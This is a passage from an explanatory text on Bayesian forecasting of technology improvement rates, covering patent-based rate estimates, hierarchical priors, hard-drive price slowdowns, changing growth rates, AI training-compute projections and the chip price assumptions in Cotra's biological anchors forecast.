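Few technologies have a long cost series, so Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, used patents to estimate improvement rates for 1,757 technologies. They sorted about five million US patents by both a US and an international classification system, and treated each sufficiently large overlap between a US class and an international class as a technology. These overlaps contain 97% of the patents.

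For each patent they measured its centrality, which is high if many chains of citations between other patents pass through it. Because citation habits differ between fields and years, they compared each patent with its position in 1,000 randomly rewired citation networks and converted the result to a percentile. They then took 30 technologies with measured improvement rates and regressed the logarithm of the rate on X, the average centrality of the technology's patents. The prediction is

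rate = c·e^(6.22X − 4.97),

where c is a correction for converting an average logarithm back into an average rate. Raising X by 0.1 multiplies the predicted rate by 1.86.

The predicted rates average 19% a year, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. They are exponents in a growth equation, so they can be used directly as values of g. The slowest is 1.9%, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, and the fastest is 229%, for managing computer networks. More than 60% of the technologies improve by less than 12.5% a year, and only 201 exceed the 36.5% that the paper associates with Moore's law.

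A lognormal distribution fits the rates best, with a median of about 0.12 and a standard deviation, ω, of 0.94 on the logarithmic scale. As a check, the logarithms of Farmer and Lafond's 53 measured rates have a standard deviation of about 0.87, which is surprisingly close given how differently the two groups obtained their rates.

The fit is poorest for the fastest technologies. The lognormal implies that about five of the 1,757 should improve by 142% a year or more, but 20 do. All 20 involve software, and Singh and colleagues say researchers have rarely measured software performance over long periods. The top of the distribution, which matters most for AI, is therefore largely extrapolated from a regression on 30 technologies.

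Predicted rates also vary less than true rates, because they omit the variation not captured by the regression. The reported correlation between centrality and the logarithm of the measured rate is 0.8. If that held for all 1,757 technologies, the true ω would be about 0.94/0.8, or 1.2.

### Estimating the prior with a hierarchical model

A hierarchical model turns such a collection into a prior. It has two levels. For technology j, the measured growth rate ĝⱼ scatters around the true rate gⱼ with standard error sⱼ, and the true rates themselves scatter around a population mean g₀ with standard deviation τ:

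ĝⱼ ~ N(gⱼ, sⱼ²)

gⱼ ~ N(g₀, τ²).

The forecaster first estimates τ. The measured rates vary because the technologies differ and because each measurement has an error, so their variance is about τ² plus the average sⱼ². For the 53 series, the measured variance is 0.0237. Under the random walk, sⱼ² is Kⱼ² divided by the number of yearly changes, and the average sⱼ² is 0.0017. Subtracting this average leaves τ² = 0.022, or τ = 0.15, so nearly all the spread comes from real differences between technologies.

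She next estimates g₀ as a weighted average of the measured rates, with weights 1/(τ² + sⱼ²). A full Bayesian analysis would also put a prior on g₀ and τ and carry the uncertainty about them into the result. Uncertainty about g₀ hardly matters with 53 series, but uncertainty about τ can matter a great deal when there are only four or five.

Each technology's estimate is then the precision-weighted average of g₀ and its own measured rate, with weight wⱼ = τ²/(τ² + sⱼ²) on the measured rate. This moves the estimate towards the population mean, an effect called shrinkage, which is greatest for noisy or short series. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) explains that a model with shrinkage fits each group's own data less well but usually predicts new data better. A technology with no data has wⱼ = 0, so its forecast is the population distribution.

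The table shows shrinkage for five of Farmer and Lafond's series. The normal version uses g₀ = 0.11 and τ = 0.15. The lognormal version applies the same steps to ln g, with a median of 0.067 and ω = 0.87.

| Technology | Yearly changes | Measured g | s | Estimate, normal population | Estimate, lognormal population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 33 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Laser diodes | 12 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
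| Computer memory | 36 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hard disk drives | 19 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| DNA sequencing | 12 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

For most technologies, the choice between a normal and a lognormal population makes little difference, but DNA sequencing has an estimated halving time of 26 months under the normal and 13 months under the lognormal. In a normal population with a standard deviation of 0.15, a true rate of 0.84 is almost impossible, so the model attributes most of the measured speed to chance. The lognormal allows for a few very fast technologies, so its estimate stays much closer to the measurement.

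Marketing researchers were using this approach decades ago. Lenk and Rao, in *New Models from Old* (1990), forecast the sales of new durable products with priors estimated from dissimilar earlier products. Before a product's launch, the forecast was the average for the earlier products, and it adapted as sales data came in. Their model described adoption, which eventually levels off, unlike growth at a constant rate. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) studies this S-shaped growth with a method tested on other technologies. Its 90% interval for solar electricity in 2050 is still wide, running from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a 16-fold difference.

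### The prior in the forecast-error formula

The prior reduces only the part of the forecast error that comes from not knowing g. Because it counts as K²/τ² extra years of data (the prior-equivalent years), the forecast variance at horizon h becomes

K²(h + h²/(m + K²/τ²)).

For example, if K = 0.4, τ = 0.26 (the spread from Singh and colleagues), and the horizon is ten years, then two years of data with no prior give a 95% range from about 1/430 of the central forecast to about 430 times it. The prior reduces this factor of 430 to about 90. With five years of data, the prior reduces the factor from 73 to 45. Even if the forecaster knew g exactly, the factor would be 12.

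These improvements are averages over technologies drawn from the population, and an unusual technology can do worse. Its estimate has less random error but is biased towards g₀. Comparing the two effects shows that the prior reduces the expected squared error whenever the true rate satisfies

|g − g₀| < √(2τ² + s²).

With g₀ = 0.19 and five years of data, the right-hand side is 0.41, so the prior helps for any technology with g below 0.60. That includes all of Farmer and Lafond's series except DNA sequencing. A forecaster would do better on average to ignore this normal prior for something that grows as fast as training compute.

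### Faster technologies are noisier

The calculations above use the same K for every technology. But when Farmer and Lafond plotted noise against speed, they found that the two rise together:

K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76g,

with an R² of 0.87. They knew of no reason to expect this in advance. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations.

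With this relation, the weight of the prior depends on how fast the technology improves. The table gives the prior-equivalent years for τ = 0.26, both with this relation and with another curve that Farmer and Lafond fitted to the same points, K ≈ 0.51g^0.72.

| Growth rate g | Halving or doubling time | K, straight line | Prior-equivalent years | K, curve | Prior-equivalent years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
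| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 0.40 | 2.3 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 months | 1.16 | 20 | 0.68 | 7 |

For a slow technology, a couple of months of data get as much weight as the prior. At g = 0.5, similar to hard drives or transistors, it takes more than two years of data to match the prior's weight under the straight-line fit, and 21 years to get 90% of the weight. The last row is an extrapolation, because no series in the sample has g above 0.84. The two fits agree closely for slow technologies but differ almost threefold at g = 1.5, and DNA sequencing, the most extreme point, strongly influences the straight line.

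Using the narrower τ of 0.15 from Farmer and Lafond's own series would triple all these figures. Autocorrelation would nearly double them again, because when a shock in one year continues into the next, each extra year of data contains less new information about g. With θ = 0.63, the formula in Lafond and colleagues gives a long-run variance of about 1.9 times K².

The twenty-year result is strange, since it implies that the faster a technology improves, the longer a forecaster should wait before believing the trend. This happens because the normal prior has the same width at every improvement rate, while the noise grows in proportion to g.

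On the logarithmic scale the problem disappears. A small error of s in g is an error of about s/g in ln g. Since s = K/√m and K is roughly 0.76g, the standard error of ln g is about 0.76/√m, whatever the value of g. With a prior of width ω on ln g, the prior-equivalent years are

0.76²/ω² ≈ 0.58/ω².

With ω = 0.94, this is 0.65 years for both slow and fast technologies. The data get 90% of the weight after about six years. Allowing for autocorrelation lengthens these periods to roughly 1.2 and 11 years. The approximation is rough for very short series, where the standard error of ln g is large, and it fails if the measured slope is negative.

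The next table compares the two priors for technologies measured at g = 0.4 (about the rate at which AI chips have improved in performance per dollar) and g = 1.5. The illustrative calculation takes K from the straight-line relation at the measured rate, and centres the normal prior on 0.19 and the lognormal on 0.12.

| Measured g | Years of data | Doubling time, data alone | Doubling time, normal prior | Doubling time, lognormal prior |
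|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 21 months | 27 months | 28 months |
| 0.4 | 14 | 21 months | 22 months | 22 months |
| 1.5 | 2 | 5.5 months | 27 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 14 | 5.5 months | 11 months | 6.2 months |

After two years, a forecaster with the normal prior would estimate the same doubling time for both technologies, although one had grown almost four times as fast as the other. She would expect the faster one to take 22 years to improve a thousandfold, compared with about nine years under the lognormal prior. This is a strong reason to express a prior from this population in terms of ln g. The normal prior also gives a 23% probability that a technology is getting worse, but only two of the 66 measured series did.

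### Is AI a draw from this population?

The hierarchical model assumes that the technologies are exchangeable. Before seeing the growth rates, the forecaster has no reason to expect one technology to grow faster than another, so she could swap their names without changing her beliefs. The technologies can be very different, as long as she doesn't know which differences affect their growth rates.

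A forecaster knows that AI is a computing technology, and these tend to improve faster than others. Of the 174 computing and communications technologies in the patent study, 106 (61%) improve faster than Moore's law, compared with about 6% of the other technologies. Farmer and Lafond's series are even less like AI. Of the 53 series, 39 are in the chemicals category, many from a book published in 1972, and only four are computer hardware. Farmer and Lafond chose their series mainly by availability, and Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that the database is not a representative sample.

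She could restrict the population to hardware. The four hardware series (transistors, computer memory, hard disks and laser diodes) have a mean g of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.09. If τ were 0.09, the prior would carry as much weight as about 17 years of data, compared with about two for the whole population. The hardware mean is probably a better centre for a prior on AI hardware, but four series are too few to estimate the spread reliably. A 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.05 to 0.34, so the prior could carry as much weight as 50 years of data or just over one.

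Keeping all the technologies and adding a predictor avoids some of this difficulty. The prior then has a different centre for each technology but a width estimated from the whole collection. One such predictor is the centrality of a technology's patents. If the patent regression's correlation of 0.8 holds generally, knowing this centrality reduces ω from about 1.2 to 0.7 and gives the prior as much weight as 14 months of data instead of five. Other characteristics could also be predictors. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then use the ratings to choose among distributions of past cost reductions. In tests on concentrating solar power, onshore wind and solar modules, 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with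 actual costs.

The prior is also more informative about some quantities than others. Chip price-performance and algorithmic efficiency resemble the series in these collections because both measure how much a fixed input achieves, and the growth in chip performance per dollar is fairly typical of technologies in general. Training compute is less comparable because it can grow simply when companies spend more. Growth in training costs is growth in spending, so the prior provides little information about it.

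The shocks may also differ in how long they last. In the cost series, θ = 0.63 implies a correlation of about 0.45 between one year's change and the next. The correlation was negative for the largest training runs, so the noise-speed relation is a poor guide to the persistence of their shocks.

The broad population is still useful. Farmer and Lafond call it a bold assumption that all technologies follow the same kind of random process, but their forecast errors for very different products fell close to one curve. The evidence is better for a common process than for a common average growth rate. A forecaster could reasonably take the form of the noise from all technologies and the centre of her prior from computing. If a series has growth far outside the range of the collection, she should also allow some probability that it came from a different population.

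### Expert judgment as an alternative

A forecaster could ask experts how fast a technology will improve instead of relying on data from past technologies. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested both approaches on six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They compared past expert forecasts, and forecasts from models fitted to earlier data, with actual costs in 2019. The models extrapolated cost trends over either time or cumulative production.

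The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, a research centre connected with the study, reports that the middle of the models' forecasts was also closer for five of the six technologies. The longest forecasts covered only ten years, and the study cautions against concluding that models are better in general. In new forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were again mostly narrower than the models'.

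If an expert states half the uncertainty she should, outweighing her prior takes four times as many years of data. A forecaster who has only expert opinion to go on should probably widen that prior before updating.

A prior based on past technologies can still have a biased centre. In five of the six cases, both the expert and the model forecasts of cost were too high. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is structural change across the energy sector, as policy, markets and social pressure sped up several technologies at once. The hierarchical model treats each technology's departure from the average as independent, so it would count six technologies that sped up together as six separate pieces of evidence. It also assumes that each growth rate stays constant, and a long history is much less useful if the rate has changed.

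## Hard-drive prices and growth rates that change

Disk storage is a good test of how useful a long history is. The cost per gigabyte fell quickly for about thirty years, so by 2010 a forecaster had far more data than anyone has on AI. The decline then slowed sharply. An early full Bayesian forecast of technology costs had covered hard drives a few years before the slowdown.

### An early Bayesian forecast of drive costs

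*Cost (or Price) Forecasting in the Face of Technological Advance* (Harville and Yashchin, 2007) forecasts the costs of hard drives with different capacities and rotation speeds. The model relates the past, present and future costs of each version to one another and to the costs of the other versions. Forecasts for a version with a short history can therefore use data from the others, much as in a hierarchical model. The model also includes a form of Moore's law in which progress varies randomly.

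A model with this many unknowns has no short formula for its posterior. Harville and Yashchin chose a fairly tractable prior and used Gibbs sampling, which replaces one hard calculation with many easy ones. The method works whenever each unknown has a simple distribution once the others are fixed. In the random walk with drift, for example, a forecaster may not know either the growth rate g or the yearly noise K. Starting from a guess for K, she repeats three steps:

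1. Given K, draw a value of g from its normal posterior, centred on the precision-weighted average.
2. Given that g, draw a new K² from its inverse-gamma posterior.
3. Given both, simulate a path of future costs.

After enough repetitions, the draws behave like a sample from the joint posterior, and the simulated paths show the range of possible costs. Gibbs sampling also solves the earlier problem of a prior on g whose width does not depend on K. *Bayes inference for technological substitution data with data-based transformation* had already used the method in technology forecasting, applying it to the rate at which one technology replaces another.

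Harville and Yashchin tested their method on five years of quarterly costs by forecasting costs for dates that had already passed. The forecasts beat certain benchmarks at long range but not at short range. The long-range result makes sense because an error in the growth rate matters more as the horizon lengthens. Over a few months, temporary market conditions probably matter more than the trend. Harville and Yashchin note that information from outside the cost data could improve the forecasts. Such information would have been especially useful a few years later.

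### How the price decline slowed

*Prices for Data Storage Equipment and the State of IT Innovation* (Byrne 2015) lists average price changes from a long series compiled by John McCallum, along with growth in areal density, the amount of data that fits on a given area of disk. The last two columns are conversions.

| Period | Growth in areal density per year | Fall in price per gigabyte per year | g | Halving time |
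|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1996 | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 16 months |
| 1996–2003 | 100% | 51% | 0.71 | 12 months |
| 2003–2010 | 30% | 34% | 0.42 | 20 months |
| 2010–2014 | 10% | 13% | 0.14 | 5 years |

Forecasters had good reason to expect the fast decline to continue. Friese (2008), in a talk to cost estimators, cited three earlier studies that put the yearly fall between 35% and 45%. According to DSHR's Blog (2017), which covers digital preservation, people in early 2011 widely regarded falls of 30–40% a year as a law of nature. At that rate, anyone who could afford to store data for a few years could afford to store it forever.

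The purchase records in Backblaze's *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* show how far off such a forecast would have been. Backblaze, a cloud-storage company, paid $0.114 per gigabyte in 2009 and $0.0144 in November 2022, which gives a g of 0.15. As an illustration, a forecaster who started from the 2009 price and assumed a fall of 40% a year would have expected about a hundredth of a cent per gigabyte by late 2022. The actual price was about 150 times higher. At 35% a year it would have been about 50 times higher than forecast, and at 45% about 490 times. (Backblaze's own figure of 0.52% a month divides the total percentage fall by the number of months. The compound rate is 1.2%.)

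Hard-drive prices began falling more slowly in 2010, according to DSHR's Blog. A forecaster could easily have mistaken the slowdown for a temporary shock at first, because floods in Thailand destroyed 40% of the world's disk manufacturing capacity in October 2011, and Byrne reports that drive prices rose 63% in 2012. But in 2014, two and a half years after the floods, storage still cost more than seven times what the old trend implied. The blog projected that this multiple would reach 130 to 300 by 2020 if prices fell by 10% to 20% a year. Those figures imply that prices fell by roughly 50% a year under the old trend, so a forecaster who had assumed 30–40% would have been less wrong. The blog's 10% to 20% range held up well, since Backblaze's price roughly halved between 2013 and 2017, a fall of about 16% a year.

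*Even more bad news about disks* (February 2010), on DSHR's Blog, predicted the slowdown, saying that the cost curve would flatten or even rise for some years. The post cited a Seagate speaker who saw no technological barrier to an 8-terabyte desktop drive by 2013, but no way to make money selling one for $100. Most consumers could not fill the drives they had, and laptops were replacing desktop computers. A statistical model fitted to past prices could have included this argument only if someone had added it through the prior.

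In the Federal Reserve's price index for storage equipment, which holds quality constant, most of the slowdown came before 2010. Average g was 0.50 from 2000 to 2004, 0.28 from 2004 to 2010, and 0.23 from 2010 to 2023. Comparing only the averages before and after 2010, 0.37 and 0.23, makes it look like a milder slowdown than Backblaze's at the same date. Extrapolating the 2000–2010 average would have put the 2023 index too low by a factor of 5.7, a much smaller error than for Backblaze's drives.

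Prices have since risen. The Federal Reserve's index went up 35% in 2024, and Shanklin (2026) reports in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* that hard drives and solid-state drives have doubled in price because of demand from AI data centres. A doubling reverses more than four years of falling prices at Backblaze's average rate.

### If the growth rate drifts

The models so far have assumed that g is constant. The simplest alternative is to let it take a random walk of its own:

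y(t) = y(t − 1) + g(t) + n(t)

g(t) = g(t − 1) + u(t),

where y, n and K have the same meaning as before, and q, the standard deviation of u, measures how much the underlying rate changes from year to year.

Old data are now less relevant, because they measure a growth rate that has since changed. With T years of data, the variance of the estimated growth rate is about K²/T, and another year of data reduces it by about K²/T². Meanwhile, drift adds q² to the variance each year. The two effects balance when

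K²/T² = q², or T = K/q.

With K = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the usable history is therefore about four years. Older data still count, but less and less. Once the series is long, an exact calculation gives the newest year's change 22% of the weight, and each earlier year's change gets 22% less weight than the following year's.

The next table shows the effect on the Moore's-law prior, which had a width of τ = 0.3. When the rate drifts, the prior applies to g in the first year, and the standard deviation applies to g in the latest year.

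| Years of data | Weight on the prior, constant g | Standard deviation of g | Weight on the prior, drifting g | Standard deviation of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 0.21 | 45% | 0.22 |
| 5 | 26% | 0.15 | 19% | 0.19 |
| 14 | 11% | 0.10 | 2% | 0.19 |
| 50 | 3% | 0.06 | under 0.001% | 0.19 |

If the rate drifts, the forecaster forgets her starting prior faster, but she stops learning after about five years. The variance approaches a limit of

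(√(q⁴ + 4q²K²) − q²)/2,

which is close to qK when q is small. Fifty years of data then leave her about as uncertain of the current growth rate as five.

Her forecasts are also much less certain, because the rate will keep changing. With fourteen years of data, the 95% range for a forecast ten years ahead runs from about 1/350 of the central estimate to about 350 times it, compared with 1/24 to 24 times when the rate is constant.

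A range that wide would have been sensible for disks. Farmer and Lafond's hard-disk series implies a K of about 0.3, and with that K, the differences between McCallum's three averages before 2010 suggest a q of roughly 0.1. A forecaster in 2010 who assumed a constant rate and used all the data since 1988 would have estimated g at 0.55 and given a 0.6% probability to an average of 0.14 or less over the next four years. With a drifting rate, she would have estimated g at 0.44 and given that outcome a 12% probability. She would not have predicted the slowdown with either model, but with the second she would have treated it as an ordinary risk.

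### If the growth rate returns to a long-run mean

A random walk in g has no preferred level, so a rate of 0.15 is as likely to fall further as to recover. Many forecasters believe instead that an unusual growth rate will eventually return to normal:

g(t) = μ + φ(g(t − 1) − μ) + u(t).

Here μ is the long-run mean, and φ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of any departure from that mean that remains a year later. With φ = 0.8, half of a departure disappears in about three years.

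Averaged over the next h years, expected growth is a weighted average of the current rate and μ. The weight on the current rate is

φ(1 − φ^h)/(h(1 − φ)).

This weight falls towards zero as the horizon lengthens. As an illustration, suppose two forecasters both know that g for disk prices is currently 0.15. One believes that this is the new long-run mean, and the other expects an eventual return to 0.40. With φ = 0.8, their forecasts are:

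| Years ahead | Weight on the long-run mean | Price falls by a factor of, if μ = 0.15 | If μ = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46% | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 64% | 4.5 | 22 |
| 20 | 80% | 20 | 1,100 |

They agree completely about the present, but their predictions for prices in twenty years differ by a factor of more than 50. Better measurements of the current rate would not reduce that difference.

More years of data would eventually help, but slowly, because several unusual years in a row may all belong to the same departure from the mean. In a long series, a prior of width τ on μ counts as about

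(K² + q²/(1 − φ)²)/τ²

years of data. With K = 0.4, q = 0.1, φ = 0.8 and τ = 0.3, this is 4.6 years, compared with 1.8 when g is constant, and the data need about 41 years to get 90% of the weight instead of 16. If φ is closer to 1, learning about μ takes longer still.

A short data series gives little evidence about whether a growth rate is drifting or slowly returning to a mean. The forecaster therefore has to choose largely on other grounds, and for distant dates that choice may affect the forecast more than anything in the recent data.

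### Information technologies that sped up

Growth rates can rise as well as fall. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, studied six measures of progress, covering data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, and the cost of each. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. Nagy and colleagues fitted the curve

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

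which becomes an ordinary exponential as λ approaches zero. Its doubling time changes by 0.693λ years each year, so a λ of −0.2, for example, would shorten the doubling time by about 1.7 months a year. The estimated λ was significantly below zero in all six series, even after allowing for correlated errors. Constant exponential growth was a poor description of every one of them.

With a negative λ, the doubling time eventually reaches zero and the curve goes to infinity, which is physically impossible. The trend therefore has to change before then, but the estimated dates were too uncertain to be useful. Two exponential trends joined at a break fitted about as well, and scored slightly better on five of the six series after a penalty for extra parameters. Nagy and colleagues still expected the two-trend model to forecast poorly, since a trend that has broken once could break again. The curves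 are close together over the period with data and diverge widely afterwards.

Each series also follows the record across successive technologies. The storage data run from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks. A record can speed up when a new technology takes over, even if each individual technology slows down as it matures. Disk prices fell faster from 1996 to 2003 than in the eight years before. A 2003 forecast of further acceleration would have been even further off over the following decade than a forecast of a constant rate. AI time horizons (the length of task that AI systems can complete) have also grown faster since 2024, which raises the same question of whether the acceleration will continue.

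### A prior on when fast compute growth ends

In 2022, Epoch AI used a version of this reasoning to project AI training compute, which had been doubling about every six months. It assumed that growth would eventually return to a doubling every 20 months, roughly Moore's law, because spending cannot outgrow the economy forever. Epoch AI put its prior on the date of that return, the "reversion date".

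The prior combined three scenarios for how long falling computing costs and specialised hardware could sustain the fast trend. In the slowest, the cost of computation takes 12 years to fall tenfold, and in the fastest it takes four. The growth rate in year t is a weighted geometric mean of the fast rate and the Moore's-law rate:

g(t) = g_fast^v(t) × g_Moore^(1 − v(t)), where v(t) = exp(−(t − 2022)²/(2R²))

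and R is the number of years from 2022 to the reversion date. Growth therefore slows gradually. (Epoch AI describes v as one half at the reversion date, but the formula gives 0.61.) The growth columns below are illustrative calculations that use a single reversion date for each scenario.

| Scenario | Tenfold fall in computing cost | Fast trend lasts | Prior weight | Growth per year in 2026 | Growth per year in 2032 |
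|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | 8 years | 0.75 | 3.3× | 2.1× |
| Middle | 7 years | 12 years | 0.20 | 3.7× | 2.6× |
| Bullish | 4 years | 18 years | 0.05 | 3.8× | 3.2× |

Epoch AI projected that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, with an interval from 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶, six times the central figure and well above the interval. Faster growth explains only part of the gap, since growing 5× a year instead of 4× adds a factor of about two over three years. The rest must come from the starting level or from Grok 4 lying above the trend. The simulations varied the growth rates and the reversion date but apparently not the scatter of individual models around the trend, which would help explain why the interval was too narrow.

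Even so, the error is weak evidence about when growth will slow. The three scenarios still have similar growth rates in 2026, so the data so far barely distinguish them. Suppose compute grew 5× a year for the four years after 2022, with permanent shocks and K = 0.4. Bayes' rule would lower the weight on the bearish scenario only from 75% to 70%, and raise the weight on the bullish one from 5% to 6.5%. The scenarios differ clearly only in the 2030s, so until then a forecaster's view of the reversion date depends almost entirely on her prior and on evidence from outside the series.

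The fast trend may not have continued to the end of 2026. Epoch AI still reports growth of 5× a year since 2020, but Grok 4, from July 2025, remains the largest run in its summary of key findings. At 5× a year, the record would by now be about 5 × 10²⁷ operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including post-training. A commenter replies that the statement leaves room for larger runs, and guesses that Anthropic's next big run, delayed until January 2027, will use 1.5 × 10²⁷. If that guess were right and no other developer trained a larger model, the record would have grown only about 2× a year since Grok 4.

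The supply of chips offers better evidence about the reversion date. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year, down from about 6× in 2023. If, for example, the three companies' combined compute grew 5× a year while the world total grew 2.5×, their share would double every year and reach 100% around 2027. Their growth would have to slow before then unless chip production sped up. Epoch AI thinks a speedup would require dramatic economic changes, because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. A company could still use more of its chips for a single training run, or train for longer. But longer runs have already supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that compute growth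 could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

These limits suggest that growth would first slow to the growth rate of chip production, which is still much faster than Moore's law. The 2022 projection for 2030 was about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. Training compute would reach that level in mid-2030 if it grew 2.5× a year from Grok 4's level, matching the current growth rate of chip sales. At 5× a year, it would reach 1.6 × 10³⁰ by then, more than 30 times as much. The 2022 projection could therefore be right for 2030 even though it was too low for 2025.

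## Computing price-performance in the biological anchors forecast

Most of the recent growth in training compute has come from higher spending. That cannot continue for long, so a forecast that runs to the end of the century depends heavily on the price of computation. The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

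### From a compute requirement to a date

In the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra defines transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her report estimates when a developer could afford the computation to train it.

She first needs a distribution for the number of operations that training would take with 2020 methods. Nobody has trained such a system, so she uses six comparisons with biology, or "anchors". Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists her medians and weights:

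| Anchor | Basis for the requirement | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
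| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has improved its performance. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are too low.

Three trends starting in 2025 then determine what a developer can afford. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, levelling off after about six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion and doubles every two to two and a half years (accounts of the model differ), up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The computation needed for a given result halves every 2 to 3.5 years, with a limit on the total gain that depends on the anchor. Training is affordable in a given year if

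spending × operations per dollar × efficiency gain ≥ operations required with 2020 methods.

The probability for that year is the share of the requirement distribution that meets this condition. For example, Cotra's original starting value of 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar grows to about 4 × 10²⁰ by 2050, when her spending limit is around $500 billion. That buys 2 × 10³² operations, and a thousandfold efficiency gain makes them equivalent to 2 × 10³⁵. This is enough for the medium-horizon median but well short of the long-horizon median. Her full calculation gives a 46% probability by 2050, and she rounded her median date to 2050.

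### Why 2.5 years, and who disagreed

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra's reasons for the 2.5-year halving time. Price-performance had doubled only every three to four years from about 2008 to 2018. Cotra thought this recent trend was more informative than older data and probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and continued through more than one change of hardware, so she was reluctant to extrapolate ten slow years over several decades. Nvidia's A100 chip, new in 2020, also looked more consistent with a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years. She also expected a one-time sixfold gain from chips designed for deep learning, threefold from more efficient communication within the chip and twofold from 8-bit arithmetic.

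Cotra's answer resembles a precision-weighted average, although she did not use Bayes' rule. If the old doubling time was 1.5 years and the recent one 3.5 years, her answer of 2.5 years puts about 70% of the weight on the recent growth rate. She called her price estimates "unusually unstable" and said a conversation with a hardware expert could easily change her mind.

Other forecasters could defend quite different priors:

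| Prior | Basis | Doubling time | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, popular version | Rule of thumb | 2 years | 0.35 |
| AI Impacts, long run | Since the 1940s | 2.3 years | 0.30 |
| AI Impacts, 25 years | About 1990 to 2015 | 1.2 years | 0.58 |
| AI Impacts, recent | Graphics processors up to 2017 | 3.0 to 4.8 years | 0.14 to 0.23 |
| Cotra | Judgment, for 2025 onwards | 2.5 years | 0.28 |
| Tournament superforecasters | Forecasts for 2024 to 2050 | 4.1 years | 0.17 |

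The two longer trends come from *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The slower trend comes from the group's *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, which uses two datasets of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train most AI models. One dataset records theoretical performance and the other records benchmark scores, and both show slow progress.

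The last row comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests, but only 31 or 32 of them answered each question used here. Hadshar inferred the 4.1 years from their median price forecasts for 2024 and 2050. The question asked about the retail price of a widely used processor, so participants had no reason to include gains specific to machine learning. Some also relied on outdated data and unknowingly forecast prices higher than those already available.

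### What the chip data show

Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* fits a line to 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The table also includes two subsets of those GPUs and two newer datasets.

| Chips | Period | Doubling time (interval) | g | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.46 years (95%: 2.24 to 2.72) | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| 57 GPUs with the best price-performance in a month | 2006–2021 | 2.95 years (95%: 2.54 to 3.52) | 0.23 | 0.02 |
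| 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 2006–2021 | 2.07 years (95%: 1.54 to 3.13) | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 33 machine-learning chips | 2010–2023 | 2.1 years (90%: 1.6 to 2.9) | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years (90%: 1.4 to 2.3) | 0.40 | 0.06 |

The first result nearly matches Cotra's assumption. Epoch AI considered a doubling time below two years or above three implausible for this period. It suspected that machine-learning GPUs appeared to improve faster partly because researchers were buying better chips over time. Earlier estimates had varied widely. One study found a doubling time of 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic but 1.8 years for a 16-bit format. Epoch AI suspected that the faster figure was unreliable because it was based on only nine record-setting chips.

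The fourth row is from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which counts only 32-bit operations and so misses the gains from lower-precision arithmetic. On average, chips run 8 times faster at 16 bits than at 32, and 13 times faster at 8 bits. Moving from 16 bits to 8 therefore makes them about 1.6 times faster, not far below the doubling that Cotra expected.

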